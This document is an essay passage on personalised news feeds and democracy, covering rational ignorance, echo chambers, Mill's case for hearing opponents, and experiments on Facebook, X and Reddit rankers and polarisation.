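Optimists expect such people to change their minds once they think carefully with better information. Shlegeris doubts this, because many people care more about keeping a belief central to their identity than about holding the beliefs they would hold if they knew more. If an AI told them that their faith was unfounded, they would switch to another AI. On this view, what people would prefer after careful thought is of little practical use if they refuse to think it through. Shlegeris gives no data on how many people are like this, and the argument depends on several large assumptions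 about the future.

Readers disagreed about whether anything would prevent such isolation. One thought the leading companies' rules would, because they ask models to be objective. Another answered that OpenAI's rules would let parents teach their children that the Earth is young, and would let a community's leaders control its chatbots' instructions. A third doubted that anyone would sell a chatbot that kept its users from ever talking to an honest one. This reader therefore expected most people to meet an honest chatbot eventually, and thought it could patiently change their minds.

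Shlegeris replied that people will have good reason to let a trusted AI supervise their conversations with unfamiliar chatbots, since some will try to swindle them. A filter that blocks swindlers can also block honest critics. Shlegeris also thought it would be illiberal to impose one policy on how everyone should reflect and change their minds.

The filter could pass on a critic's reasons while removing most of the manipulation. For example, a trusted assistant could retell the argument in plain words, without the music, flattery or urgency that might make it hard to resist. But this helps only people who are willing to hear the reasons, and Shlegeris argues that many are not.

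An adult who locks her feed is fixing her own initial preferences, so the objections to fixing initial preferences apply even though she chose to do it. Parfit described a young Russian socialist who was due to inherit a fortune and feared that wealth would corrupt him. He told his wife that if he lost his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Someone who tells a feed never to show her criticism of her faith, even if she later asks for it, treats her future self in much the same way. A reasonable compromise would be a lock that takes a month to open, which would protect her from a passing mood or a clever advertisement but still let her change the feed if her change of mind lasted.

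Parents choose for their children. The argument for serving each person by their own account gives Ana authority over her own feed, but it doesn't by itself give parents the same authority over a child's. Guinevere Turner sat up waiting for a spacecraft to take her to Venus because her commune had taught her to expect one, and she had not chosen that commune. The remedies for adults don't help much either, because a small child has no settled preferences to preserve and every upbringing influences a child.

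The third question, whether the person can still understand the alternatives and turn to them, needs only a small change for children. They should grow up able to understand what people outside the family believe, and to leave if they want to. Parents can keep outrage away from a seven-year-old without endangering this, but a tutor that still never mentions evolution to a sixteen-year-old, combined with software that reads all of the teenager's messages, puts it at risk. The feed does not have to be balanced to meet this standard. Parents can raise a child in their faith and choose most of what the child reads, as long as the child also learns what biologists think and has some way to talk to outsiders in private.

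## Whether individually valuable feeds harm democratic life

What Ana reads also affects people who never see her feed. She will vote on whether to close the high street, and every week she decides how to treat the shopkeepers who oppose her. Economists call such effects externalities, meaning harms or benefits to people other than the one making the choice. Ana may not count them in what she considers valuable to her, so a feed could serve her perfectly and still be bad for her town. This is an objection to the premise that a feed should aim only at what is valuable to its user, and it would hold even if the feed's estimate of her preferences were exact.

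### How everybody can lose when nobody reads

Suppose a country has a million citizens, and each can read civic news, meaning news that bears on public decisions. Each reader gives up 1 unit of value but makes the country's collective decisions slightly better, which is worth 0.00001 units to every citizen. If *n* people read, a non-reader gains 0.00001*n* units and a reader gains 0.00001*n* − 1.

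| Number who read | Gain to each reader | Gain to each non-reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.99999 | 0.00001 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 500,000 | 4 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | – |

In every row, a reader who stopped would save 1 and lose only 0.00001. People who count only their own gains therefore do better by not reading, whatever others do. If everyone reasons this way, each ends up with nothing, although each would gain 9 if everyone read. A feed that correctly chose the most valuable selection for each of the million citizens would leave civic news out of all of their feeds.

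The result depends on the size of the benefit, which nobody has measured. If each reader improved decisions by a tenth as much, the benefit from a million readers would only just make up for what they give up. Each extra reader probably adds less benefit as more people read, because another informed voter makes no difference once enough voters understand a question for the better policy to win.

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs explained in *Economic Theory of Political Action* why voters face this problem. Information about an election benefits a voter only if it improves their vote and that vote decides the result. Suppose Ana's town has 10,000 residents, the better policy is worth 100 points to each of them, and she has a 1 in 2,000 chance of casting the deciding vote. A source that raises her chance of voting for the better policy from 80% to 85% is then worth 100 × 1/2,000 × 0.05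 = 0.0025 points to her and 25 points to the town, so nearly all the benefit goes to her neighbours.

Downs concludes that for most people political ignorance is a rational response to life in a large democracy, not apathy. Exceptions include people who enjoy politics, expect a very close vote, or want to sway other voters or the government. Larcinese, in *Redistribution with Rationally Informed Voters*, argues that the demand for political news is not just a taste, like an interest in sport, because people can have other private reasons to want it.

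Rational ignorance also favours some groups over others. People usually earn their income from one or two sources but spend it on many things, so Downs expects them to study the policies that affect their earnings and neglect the rest. The shopkeepers will know the closure plan in detail, while thousands of shoppers who would each gain or lose a little will not. Downs writes in his book of the same year that the voter does not even get enough information "to discover his true views" (quoted by DBx, 2017, on the blog Cafe Hayek). Ana may therefore have no selfish reason to work out her considered preference about the street.

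Downs's voters still learn something, because "free" information reaches them through small talk, the newspaper at the barber's and the car radio. A personalised feed can cut this information off. If Ana's parents heard the council news while waiting for the weather forecast, but Ana gets the forecast from an app, she has to go looking for the council news.

### Sunstein's case for encounters nobody chose

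Cass Sunstein is partly defending that free stream. In *#Republic*, a talk about his book of that name, Sunstein (2017) objects to Facebook's description of the ideal news feed as subjective, personal and unique. He calls this an "architecture of control", and prefers the city life celebrated by the writer Jane Jacobs, in which people turn a corner and meet someone they would never have chosen to meet. Harvard Magazine's *The Internet* reports his view that newspapers, magazines and broadcasters played a similar role in the twentieth century. For example, someone looking for the football results in a printed paper would pass the council news on the way.

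Such encounters also give people something in common. Sunstein, in *The Daily We*, argues that material people would not have chosen in advance provides a diverse society with "something like a common framework for social experience". The sociologist Michael Schudson, in *Shaking Hands*, replies that common experience also comes from everyday life, and may even be growing. Ana and the shopkeepers use the same buses and schools, but people can do that for years without discussing politics. The political scientist Diana Mutz (2025), in *The Persistence of Cross-Cutting Discussion in a Politicized Public Sphere*, recalls that in 1996 most Americans' political networks contained little conversation across political lines. Everyday life is therefore a weak substitute for a newspaper that carries both sides, although personalised feeds cannot have caused this lack of conversation, because it existed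 before them.

The third part of the case is group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme when they talk to each other. Sunstein and his colleagues put people in groups of five or six in two Colorado cities, left-leaning Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. People gave their views on climate change, same-sex unions and affirmative action privately, discussed them with others from their own city, and then gave them privately again. In both cities, they became more united, more confident and more extreme.

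Sunstein offers three explanations. Most of the arguments people hear in a like-minded group favour one side. Agreement from others makes tentative people more confident, and more confident people tend to take stronger positions. Finally, anyone who disagrees may keep quiet to protect their reputation, and then find it awkward to express a different view even in an anonymous questionnaire.

Judges show a similar pattern. In controversial cases before American appeals courts, Republican appointees cast liberal votes 38% of the time and Democratic appointees 51%. When all three judges on a panel are appointees of the same party, the gap often grows from 13 points to between 30 and 40. A single appointee of the other party moderates the other two judges, even though they can outvote that judge.

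Feeds differ from discussion groups and panels, however, because Ana can scroll past the survey, while a judge has to sit with a colleague who can answer back. A one-sided feed can also leave her short of opposing arguments, and the likes under a post may make her more confident, but her reputation is at stake only if she posts or comments.

Another of Sunstein's experiments suggests that balance may not cure polarisation. He and the neuroscientist Tali Sharot asked Americans how much the planet would warm by 2100. On average, strong believers in climate change estimated 6.3°F and weak believers 3.6°F. Half then read that scientists now expected less warming than before, and the other half read that they expected more. Weak believers lowered their estimate to 2.6°F after the lower forecast but did not change it after the higher one. Strong believers raised theirs to 8.3°F after the higher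 forecast and lowered it by less than a degree after the lower one. If these effects add up, showing both forecasts to everyone would widen the gap between the two groups from 2.7 degrees to more than 4.7. Nobody in the experiment read both, so this is only a guess. People with moderate beliefs responded about equally to either forecast, so balance may work better for them.

Sunstein also thinks that people listen more to "surprising validators", people whose support for a view is unexpected. The cyclist who expects the closure to fail is one for Ana. In *The Daily We*, Sunstein suggests that media producers might have to disclose what they do to promote democratic goals, but he does not call for a legal quota or other regulation of what they show.

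### Mill's reasons for hearing opponents

John Stuart Mill gave an older defence of hearing the other side in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). The accepted opinion may be false, in which case people need its critics to correct it. Mill thinks people need to hear critics even when the opinion is true, because "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." If nobody challenges the opinion, it becomes a "dead dogma", which people repeat without knowing the grounds for it and eventually without understanding what it means.

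Mill makes an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. He estimates that in politics and morals, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answering the arguments for its rivals. He also insists that people should hear opponents' arguments from those who believe them, not in a summary by their own teachers.

Much of this benefit would go to Ana, so Mill's argument is partly about what makes her beliefs worth having. It becomes a civic argument when she votes on those beliefs, because someone who cannot say why the other side's voters are wrong is more likely to impose a mistake on them. Mill considers the reply that ordinary people can leave difficult objections to experts. He answers that even experts can deal only with objections that people are free to state.

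That answer supports freedom to publish more than it supports a balanced feed. Leaving the survey out of Ana's feed does not silence the shopkeepers, though if every resident's feed left it out, the shopkeepers would have no audience. Mill's standard is also extremely demanding. He thinks 99 in 100 educated people fail to meet it, and nobody has time to study both sides of every public question. But it might be reasonable to expect Ana to meet that standard on the one question she is about to vote on.

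### Four views of democracy and the feeds they ask for

How much citizens need to know depends on the role they are expected to play in a democracy. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, works out what kind of feed would suit each of four views of democracy. The last column applies each view to Ana's town.

| View of democracy | What it expects of citizens | What the feed provides | What Ana might see |
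|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Choose freely, and know enough to vote | What users want, with the main political issues around elections | What she asked for, plus the council's proposal before the vote |
| Participatory | Take an active part in public life | The main viewpoints in proportion to their support, in a style that moves people to act | Reports from each affected group, with dates of public meetings |
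| Deliberative | Weigh reasons with people who disagree | Viewpoints on equal terms, in a calm style | The shopkeepers' survey, because she has not considered it |
| Critical | Notice people whom society ignores | Marginal voices, often in a provocative style | Angry testimony from an outlying estate |

These feeds conflict in style as well as content. A rousing report that brings people to a public meeting would suit a participatory feed but might be wrong for a deliberative one. A deliberative feed also has to be personalised to what each reader already thinks, because the survey that challenges Ana would match the existing beliefs of Ben, who opposes the closure. Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard" for a democratic feed. Bozdağ (2015) similarly argues in *Bursting the Filter Bubble* that different theories of democracy set different benchmarks.

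The liberal feed is close to a stated-utility feed. On the liberal view, people may watch cat videos and celebrity news most of the year if they freely choose to, and a feed need not give every opinion equal space. Helberger adds conditions, including that the feed respects users' privacy and autonomy and that they can find political information elsewhere. Someone who calls Ana's one-sided feed undemocratic may therefore only be assuming a deliberative view that she does not share. But the externality does not depend on the deliberative view. Citizens have the fewest duties on the liberal view, but they still have to vote, and one person's badly informed vote affects everyone else.

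### Accurate information or equal airtime

The example of a million citizens assumes that reading makes people better voters. If civic news misled them and each reader made decisions worse by 0.00001 for everyone, each citizen would lose 11 when all of them read. The externality is therefore a reason to provide accurate information on matters the public has to decide, which is not the same as giving each side equal space. When they had time for only one verdict on the closure, Ana voted better with a like-minded outlet, while her undecided neighbour voted better with a balanced one. To help the town decide well, a feed should give them different sources.

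A feed can mislead its user even if every fact in it is true, because it selects which facts to show. Downs points out that persuaders can influence uncertain voters by supplying only the facts that favour their cause. A similar worry underlies Worsnip's obligation to read diverse sources. If the survey contains the only good figures on local trade, voters need those figures even if they weaken the cyclists' case. That is a reason to show Ana the figures, but not a reason to give half of her feed to the shopkeepers' opinions.

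A separate problem is how people treat one another. Sunstein cites findings that about a third of Democrats and nearly half of Republicans would be unhappy if their child married someone from the other party. Milli and colleagues' stated-preference feed left attacks on the other side about as common as before. If Ana enjoys reading a cyclist's insults about shopkeepers, her score includes her enjoyment but not the harm to shopkeepers when she is rude to them. The obvious remedy is to show her fewer insults rather than more posts from the other side, because contact with opponents can make matters worse. *Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles Don't Reflect Our Media Environment*, by Dubois and Renna, describes a study of Twitter conversations about Catalonia's independence referendum in which people engaged with the other side, but confrontationally.

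### When people want to be good citizens

A defender of stated-utility feeds can reply that people care about more than their own gains. In the example, one person's reading produces a total benefit of 10 for the country at a cost of 1. Someone who weights each fellow citizen's gain at just over a tenth of their own would therefore read even if nobody else did. If Ana tells her feed that she wants to vote responsibly, civic news counts towards her score.

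Some people act as though they have such aims. Dubois and Renna report that 70% of Canadians say they have done something out of concern for the accuracy of their news, and that 39% have compared how several sources covered a story. These figures are evidence against treating every reader as one of Downs's calculating voters. However, they do not measure how much effort people would make for their neighbours' sake, and some of these people may only have wanted to avoid looking foolish.

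A civic aim does not necessarily lead to a balanced feed. Ana might say she wants cleaner air in the town and ask for material to help her campaign for it. That is a civic aim too, and a participatory democrat would welcome it.

### Hearing the other side and taking part

Balance may reduce political participation. *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation* (Mutz, 2002) found that people whose acquaintances disagreed with them politically were less likely to take part in politics. Hearing good arguments on both sides can leave people unsure what they think, and taking a public stand can strain friendships with people who disagree.

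Suppose that 1,000 people like Ana each have an 80% chance of picking the better policy, and 700 of them vote. The better policy wins by 560 votes to 140, a lead of 420. Now suppose that a detailed, balanced article raises their accuracy to 85% but makes them less keen to vote, so only 600 do. The better policy then wins by 510 votes to 90, again a lead of 420, because the ten-percentage-point drop in turnout cancels the whole benefit of better judgment.

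Mutz studied networks of people who know each other, and a feed may have a weaker effect. Ana risks no friendship by reading a stranger's article, though the article could still leave her undecided. Later studies also disagree about the effect, and some find that hearing diverse views makes people more knowledgeable and more active.

Hearing disagreement also has benefits that voter turnout does not measure. *Deliberation vs. participation in blogs* (2008), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, summarises other work by Mutz finding that people who encounter opposing views are more willing to accept that those views may have a genuine rationale. So a town could have to choose between residents who understand their opponents and residents who take part in politics. A deliberative democrat would probably prefer the first group, and a participatory democrat the second.

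### Why some groups need a space of their own

Like-minded spaces can also bring new views into public debate. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, acknowledges that people of low social status tend to speak less in mixed groups and that others give their views less weight. Among themselves, they can develop arguments that a general debate would have drowned out. He suggests that the civil rights movement, feminism, environmentalism and religious conservatism benefited in this way. In *Different Media*, a reply to Sunstein, Ronald Jacobs gives the example of the African American press, which helped develop arguments that its readers could then take to wider forums.

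The same isolation can breed fanaticism, and Sunstein admits that there is no formula for telling the two cases apart. He wants people to have like-minded spaces without being cut off from everyone else. Jacobs is less worried about the internet's role, since militias and white supremacists recruited successfully through older media and personal contacts.

This defence of bubbles has a limit, because a bubble does democracy most good if other people's feeds are open to the arguments that come out of it. Suppose people on the outlying estate depend on a bus that the closure would reroute. A feed full of their neighbours' posts might help them to organise and work out what to ask for. But their argument can influence the vote only if it reaches people elsewhere in town, and Ana has never thought about that bus or asked to hear about it.

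### From a duty on citizens to a duty on feeds

Letting users state civic aims does not change what a feed shows people who have none. Suppose 400,000 of the million citizens read out of concern for others, so that every citizen gains 4 from better decisions. The other 600,000 get this benefit without reading, but they would be better off if everybody read, because each would then gain 9 even after subtracting the burden of reading. A rule that applied to everyone could therefore benefit even people who would never ask for civic news, much as taxes pay for an army that few would fund voluntarily.

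Downs considers this solution and rejects it for political information because governments cannot easily measure how well informed people are, nobody agrees on what information each citizen should have or how much, and the interference in private life would probably do more harm than good. He notes that democracies had gone no further than making young people take courses in subjects such as civics and history.

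A moral duty to be informed would not be enough to justify balancing people's feeds either. People may have a duty to give to charity, but that does not permit their bank to donate on their behalf. If Ana ought to read the survey before voting, the duty is hers, and she could fulfil it at the library. Putting the survey in her feed would not make her read it.

American free-speech law also regularly defers to listeners' choices, according to *Pluralism and Listeners' Choices Online* (2025). A companion article, *Listeners' Choices Online* (2025), argues that broadcasting forced difficult choices because everyone received the same signal, whereas online services can spare unwilling listeners without depriving willing ones. This is a good answer to disputes between speakers and listeners, but it does not address the interests of people who are neither, such as Ana's neighbours.

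Feeds do differ from banks in one important way, because they have replaced part of the free stream of information that used to reach people without any effort. An operator that removes incidental news from people's lives has some responsibility for what they stop learning. This supports a duty much smaller than a quota. Helberger discusses political scientist John Zaller's "burglar alarm" standard, under which the media need not keep everyone broadly informed but must alert them to urgent problems. A feed could follow a similar rule by showing every resident a short notice before the vote, with the date, the proposal and the best available figures on trade and buses.

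Such a notice could be worthwhile even if few people read it. In the country of a million, suppose that scrolling past it leaves each person worse off by 0.02, and that reading it leaves the reader worse off by the usual 1 but brings the usual total benefit of 10. The notice does more good than harm if at least about one person in 450 reads it who would not otherwise have read civic news. Somebody still has to choose the figures, and both campaigns will complain about them, but a single public notice is far easier to check and correct than a different balance of opinion in every resident's feed.

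## What experiments with feeds have found

The civic objection to one-sided feeds depends partly on their effects. If Ana's feed makes her think worse of the shopkeepers, or leaves the town less well informed, a different feed should do better. Researchers can test this by changing people's feeds and questioning them afterwards. Most of their experiments measure affective polarisation, often by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Nearly all of the experiments have taken place in the United States.

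### How one-sided feeds are

*Should we worry about filter bubbles?*, a 2016 review by Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, found little evidence to justify the worry. Personalisation on news sites was still at an early stage, and people who read a lot of partisan news also read more mainstream news than average. However, the review cited survey evidence that Americans with uniformly partisan news diets became more extreme during an election campaign. People choose such diets for themselves, so this evidence is more relevant to a stated-utility feed than findings about hidden algorithms are.

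In *Are Filter Bubbles Real?* (2019), the media scholar Axel Bruns argued that people do come across opposing views, and that the more important question is what they do with those views. In a 2021 review, Peter Dahlgren listed nine counterarguments to the filter bubble thesis, including that people seek out agreeable information more than they avoid disagreeable information.

These reviewers had little data from inside the platforms. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured what American adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. For the median user, 50.4% of the feed came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics, and 14.7% came from sources with opposing politics. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, and a slightly larger share got less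 than a quarter. Only 6.9% of the median user's feed was about politics, so much of the content from like-minded sources was probably non-political, such as friends' holiday photographs.

Political posts on X were much more one-sided, at least for Democrats. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that several hundred users would see in each of X's two feeds, chronological and algorithmic, in 2023. Only 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds were conservative, compared with 9.3% in their algorithmic feeds. The algorithm therefore made their feeds slightly less one-sided than their own choice of accounts had. Among Republicans and independents, whom the researchers grouped together, just over half of the political posts in either feed were conservative.

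Ranking changes do not always have much effect on how much politics people see. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines three changes that Facebook made to favour personal and conversational posts, including one in 2021 explicitly meant to make political news less visible. The estimated effect on the number of political posts in people's feeds was below 1%.

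### Adding the other side

In a 2018 study, Christopher Bail and colleagues tested a direct form of balance by paying Democrats and Republicans to follow an automated Twitter account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and media organisations on the other side. The Republicans became noticeably more conservative in their policy views. The Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

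In a Facebook experiment published in 2021, the economist Ro'ee Levy (not the philosopher of the same surname) invited some people to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets and others to up to four conservative ones. Two months later, people who had been offered opposing outlets felt slightly less hostile to the other party, but their political opinions had not changed. Facebook's algorithm showed subscribers fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones.

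These findings are compatible, because Bail's team measured policy views and Levy found an effect only on feelings. The material also differed, and Ana might read a shopkeepers' newspaper calmly but get annoyed by a politician who speaks for shopkeepers. Levy's method also fits more easily with a stated-utility feed, which could offer Ana an opposing newspaper and accept her answer. Levy's result is therefore better evidence for offering people opposing sources than for imposing them.

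### Removing like-minded sources, or the algorithm

Nyhan and colleagues also tested the effect of showing people fewer posts from their own side. For three months around the 2020 presidential election, Facebook moved every post from like-minded sources down the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers.

| Source of content | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
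| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

When an experiment reduced the number of like-minded posts in people's feeds, less than half of the freed space went to posts from the other side, so restricting like-minded content is a poor way to balance a feed. People also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

The change had no measurable effect on any of eight main attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to 55th place. This is strong evidence that three months of such a change does little, but weaker evidence about years of use or about what would have happened if Facebook had shown people more from their own side. Nyhan and colleagues note that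 Facebook supplies only a small part of the information most people see, and that minds are especially hard to change during a heated election.

In a companion experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. As Gauthier and colleagues summarise it, people used the platforms less and the political content they saw changed substantially, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

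Ranking may still have a political effect, because turning off an algorithm may not undo what it has already done. To test this, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either its algorithmic or its chronological feed, chosen at random. Among the roughly one quarter who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of questions about policy and current news. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no measurable effect on political attitudes, and neither switch changed affective polarisation.

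The likely explanation is that the algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, whom they then chose to follow. Posts from those accounts would keep appearing even in a chronological feed. This complicates the advice to treat the accounts people follow as evidence of their lasting preferences. If X gave Ana a stated-utility feed starting from the accounts she follows now, the new feed would still partly reflect what the old algorithm had shown her.

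The experiment has limits. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways nobody measured. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. The shift also reflects what X promoted in 2023, when its algorithm favoured conservative posts and showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did.

### Changing the tone

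Affective polarisation did change when researchers altered the tone of people's feeds. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that reordered American volunteers' X feeds for a week in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. It flagged posts with at least four of these features, about a tenth of what people saw.

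In an experiment with 727 people, the extension pushed flagged posts far down some participants' feeds, cutting their exposure to these posts by 91%. They ended the week feeling 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than participants with ordinary feeds. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, the extension added flagged posts that matched the user's own politics, and feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this effect had faded by the final survey. Most participants noticed no change, and the researchers found no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X.

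Cutting like-minded sources on Facebook had also reduced uncivil posts, but only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, or about one fewer a day. The comparison is rough because the two teams studied different platforms and defined hostility differently, but it suggests that hostile posts polarise people more than like-minded ones do. A calm article supporting the closure and an insult about shopkeepers may both come from cyclists, and a rule based on sources would treat them the same.

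Milli and colleagues' results suggest that ranking by stated preferences would not automatically remove such insults. But following Ana's own request for no shouting might improve her feelings about the shopkeepers more than showing her a quota of their posts.

### Five rankers over six months

A week is too short to show whether such effects last. Stray, Baker and colleagues therefore tested five new ranking methods on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 presidential election in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). They chose three through a competition among researchers and the other two themselves. Each of the 9,386 participants installed a browser extension and received either one of the new rankings or the platforms' usual one.

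The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with those significant at the 5% level in bold. A negative number means less polarisation in the third column and a worse experience in the fourth.

| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarisation | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
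| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | **−0.042** | −0.016 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with politically surprising ones | −0.020 | **−0.064** |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | **−0.044** | **−0.068** |
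| All five combined | | **−0.027** | **−0.038** |

The two bridging rankers changed the tone of feeds without adding any posts. They could move a thoughtful post by a shopkeeper up Ana's feed only if the platform had already supplied it.

Add News came closest to the balanced-exposure norm. It drew a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. It then matched the posts to the topics in each person's feed, without checking whether the proportions stayed the same.

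Challenging Stereotypes added posts that went against type, such as a prominent conservative expressing support for a Democratic politician. This resembles Sunstein's idea of surprising validators. Diverse Approval looked for posts that both sides would like, but these may challenge neither side, so common ground is not the same as variety of opinion. The team did not systematically check whether its language model could recognise such posts, so the weak result may reflect poor selection.

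The combined effect on polarisation was very small, at 0.027 standard deviations, which would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people by about one place. On the thermometer, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues point out that this would reverse about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarisation. But the thermometer result is significant only at the 10% level. The result that is significant at the 5% level is for a broader index, which also includes how comfortable people are having friends from each party.

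There are other reasons for caution. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one might have passed the 5% threshold by chance. When they excluded everyone who had used X shortly before the experiment, the effect fell to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

However, a small real effect is more likely than none. All five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, although this is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would provide, because the rankers shared a control group. Earlier results were also similar. According to Stray and colleagues, Levy's offer of opposing outlets reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, or about 1 degree.

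Adding or swapping in unfamiliar material seems to have made some feeds worse for their users. Stray and colleagues measured user experience with an index, based on asking people whether they had recently felt a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or was bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes feeds lowered this index most. The researchers suggest that negative news and surprising opinions can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued.

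This is roughly what the argument for individually valuable feeds predicts, since material that users did not choose takes up space in the feed and some of their attention. Supporters of balance can fairly reply that the loss was small. The index is also an imperfect measure of value to the user, because someone can think a post is bad for the world and still be glad to have seen it. But the ranker that moved insults down lowered polarisation about as much as Add News did, with no detectable loss for users.

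Time spent on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by about 12 seconds. Time on X rose by about 19 seconds a day, though Diverse Approval reduced it by about 30 seconds. A platform can therefore make its feed calmer or more varied without losing much of its audience.

The experiment found no overall effect on well-being, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. It also found no improvement in knowledge of the news, even among people who received extra news. The argument that one person's reading benefits everyone depends on readers learning something, so this result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that adding news to feeds will make voters better informed. But the experiment measured knowledge only by asking people whether a handful of recent headlines were true, so someone who had learned why a policy was failing might have scored no better.

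The extension worked only in desktop browsers, so participants who also used the apps on their phones still saw ordinary feeds there. This probably made the measured effects smaller.

### When one person's clicks change another's feed

In most of these experiments, what participants clicked had little or no effect on what other participants saw. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site to study that feedback. It worked as follows:

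1. A participant gave their position on a topic, such as immigration or climate change, on a five-point scale from left to right.
2. The site showed them ten articles about one event, two for each point on the scale, and they clicked on one.
3. They could then say whether they would like or share the article.
4. The site added to the article's popularity and reordered the list for later participants.

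In the neutral version, everyone saw the same list and each click added one point. In the other version, people on the left, in the centre and on the right had separate lists, and a click followed by a like or share added 101 points.

Among 1,534 participants, the version with separate lists and rewards led people on the left and right to click about 20% more on the most partisan articles from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist articles. The researchers attribute this to the most partisan people, who liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked, compared with 30–40% for everyone else. This moved their favourites up the list that less partisan people on the same side saw, and people click more on articles near the top.

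The experiment changed the lists and the reward together, but the researchers also ran simulations that changed one at a time. In the simulations, separate lists alone drove the two sides' reading further apart than the reward for likes and shares alone. A stated-utility feed could therefore have a similar problem. If Ana's feed ignored her likes but estimated the value of articles from what other cyclists read, it could still drift towards the tastes of the keenest campaigners. A feed that relied on her own instructions would avoid much of this problem. The experiment measured only what people clicked, so it does not show that anyone's opinions or feelings changed.

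### Changing everybody's feed

An experiment on a few thousand people doesn't change the rest of the platform. If X demoted insults for everyone, people who write for attention would have less reason to write them, and readers would see fewer to share. Stray and colleagues therefore expect that their rankers would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them.

Suppose a calmer feed directly reduces each user's polarisation by 1.5 degrees, and each further degree by which everyone else becomes less polarised reduces it by another *r* degrees, because other people's posts improve. The total effect is then

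1.5 / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the effect doubles to 3 degrees. But writers might respond with new kinds of provocation that the software does not recognise. If that lowered *r* to −0.5, the effect would shrink to 1 degree. None of the feed experiments measured *r*, so we can't tell from their small average effects what changing a whole platform would do.

Modelling can supplement experiments, though it depends on assumptions about how people behave. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates what would happen if every user had a chronological feed. Engagement would fall by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but in about a third of the months it would rise. A trial lasting a few weeks could therefore give the wrong impression of the effect on engagement. The model also predicts that users' attention would spread more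 evenly across the accounts they already follow, but it does not cover polarisation.

How strongly the evidence supports or undermines a balance rule depends on the rule's purpose. If the aim is to make Ana less hostile to shopkeepers, the results favour removing insults before adding opposing opinions. The experiments offer little guidance on how to help her vote well, because none tested whether a different feed led people to choose better policies. They also didn't test Mill's claim that people understand their own opinions better after hearing opponents defend theirs.

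Nobody has given a whole population a feed based on what users say they want. Milli and colleagues' test of such a feed was small and did not last for months. A better test would give this feed to everyone in one group of towns, add a quota of opposing views in a second group, and remove insults in a third. Before a local vote, researchers would ask residents what they knew about the proposal and how they felt about opponents. Months later, they would ask whether residents were glad of what they had read.

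Such a test would need about 17,000 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Surveying people beforehand would reduce that number, but assigning whole towns rather than individuals to each group would increase it, because neighbours influence one another.
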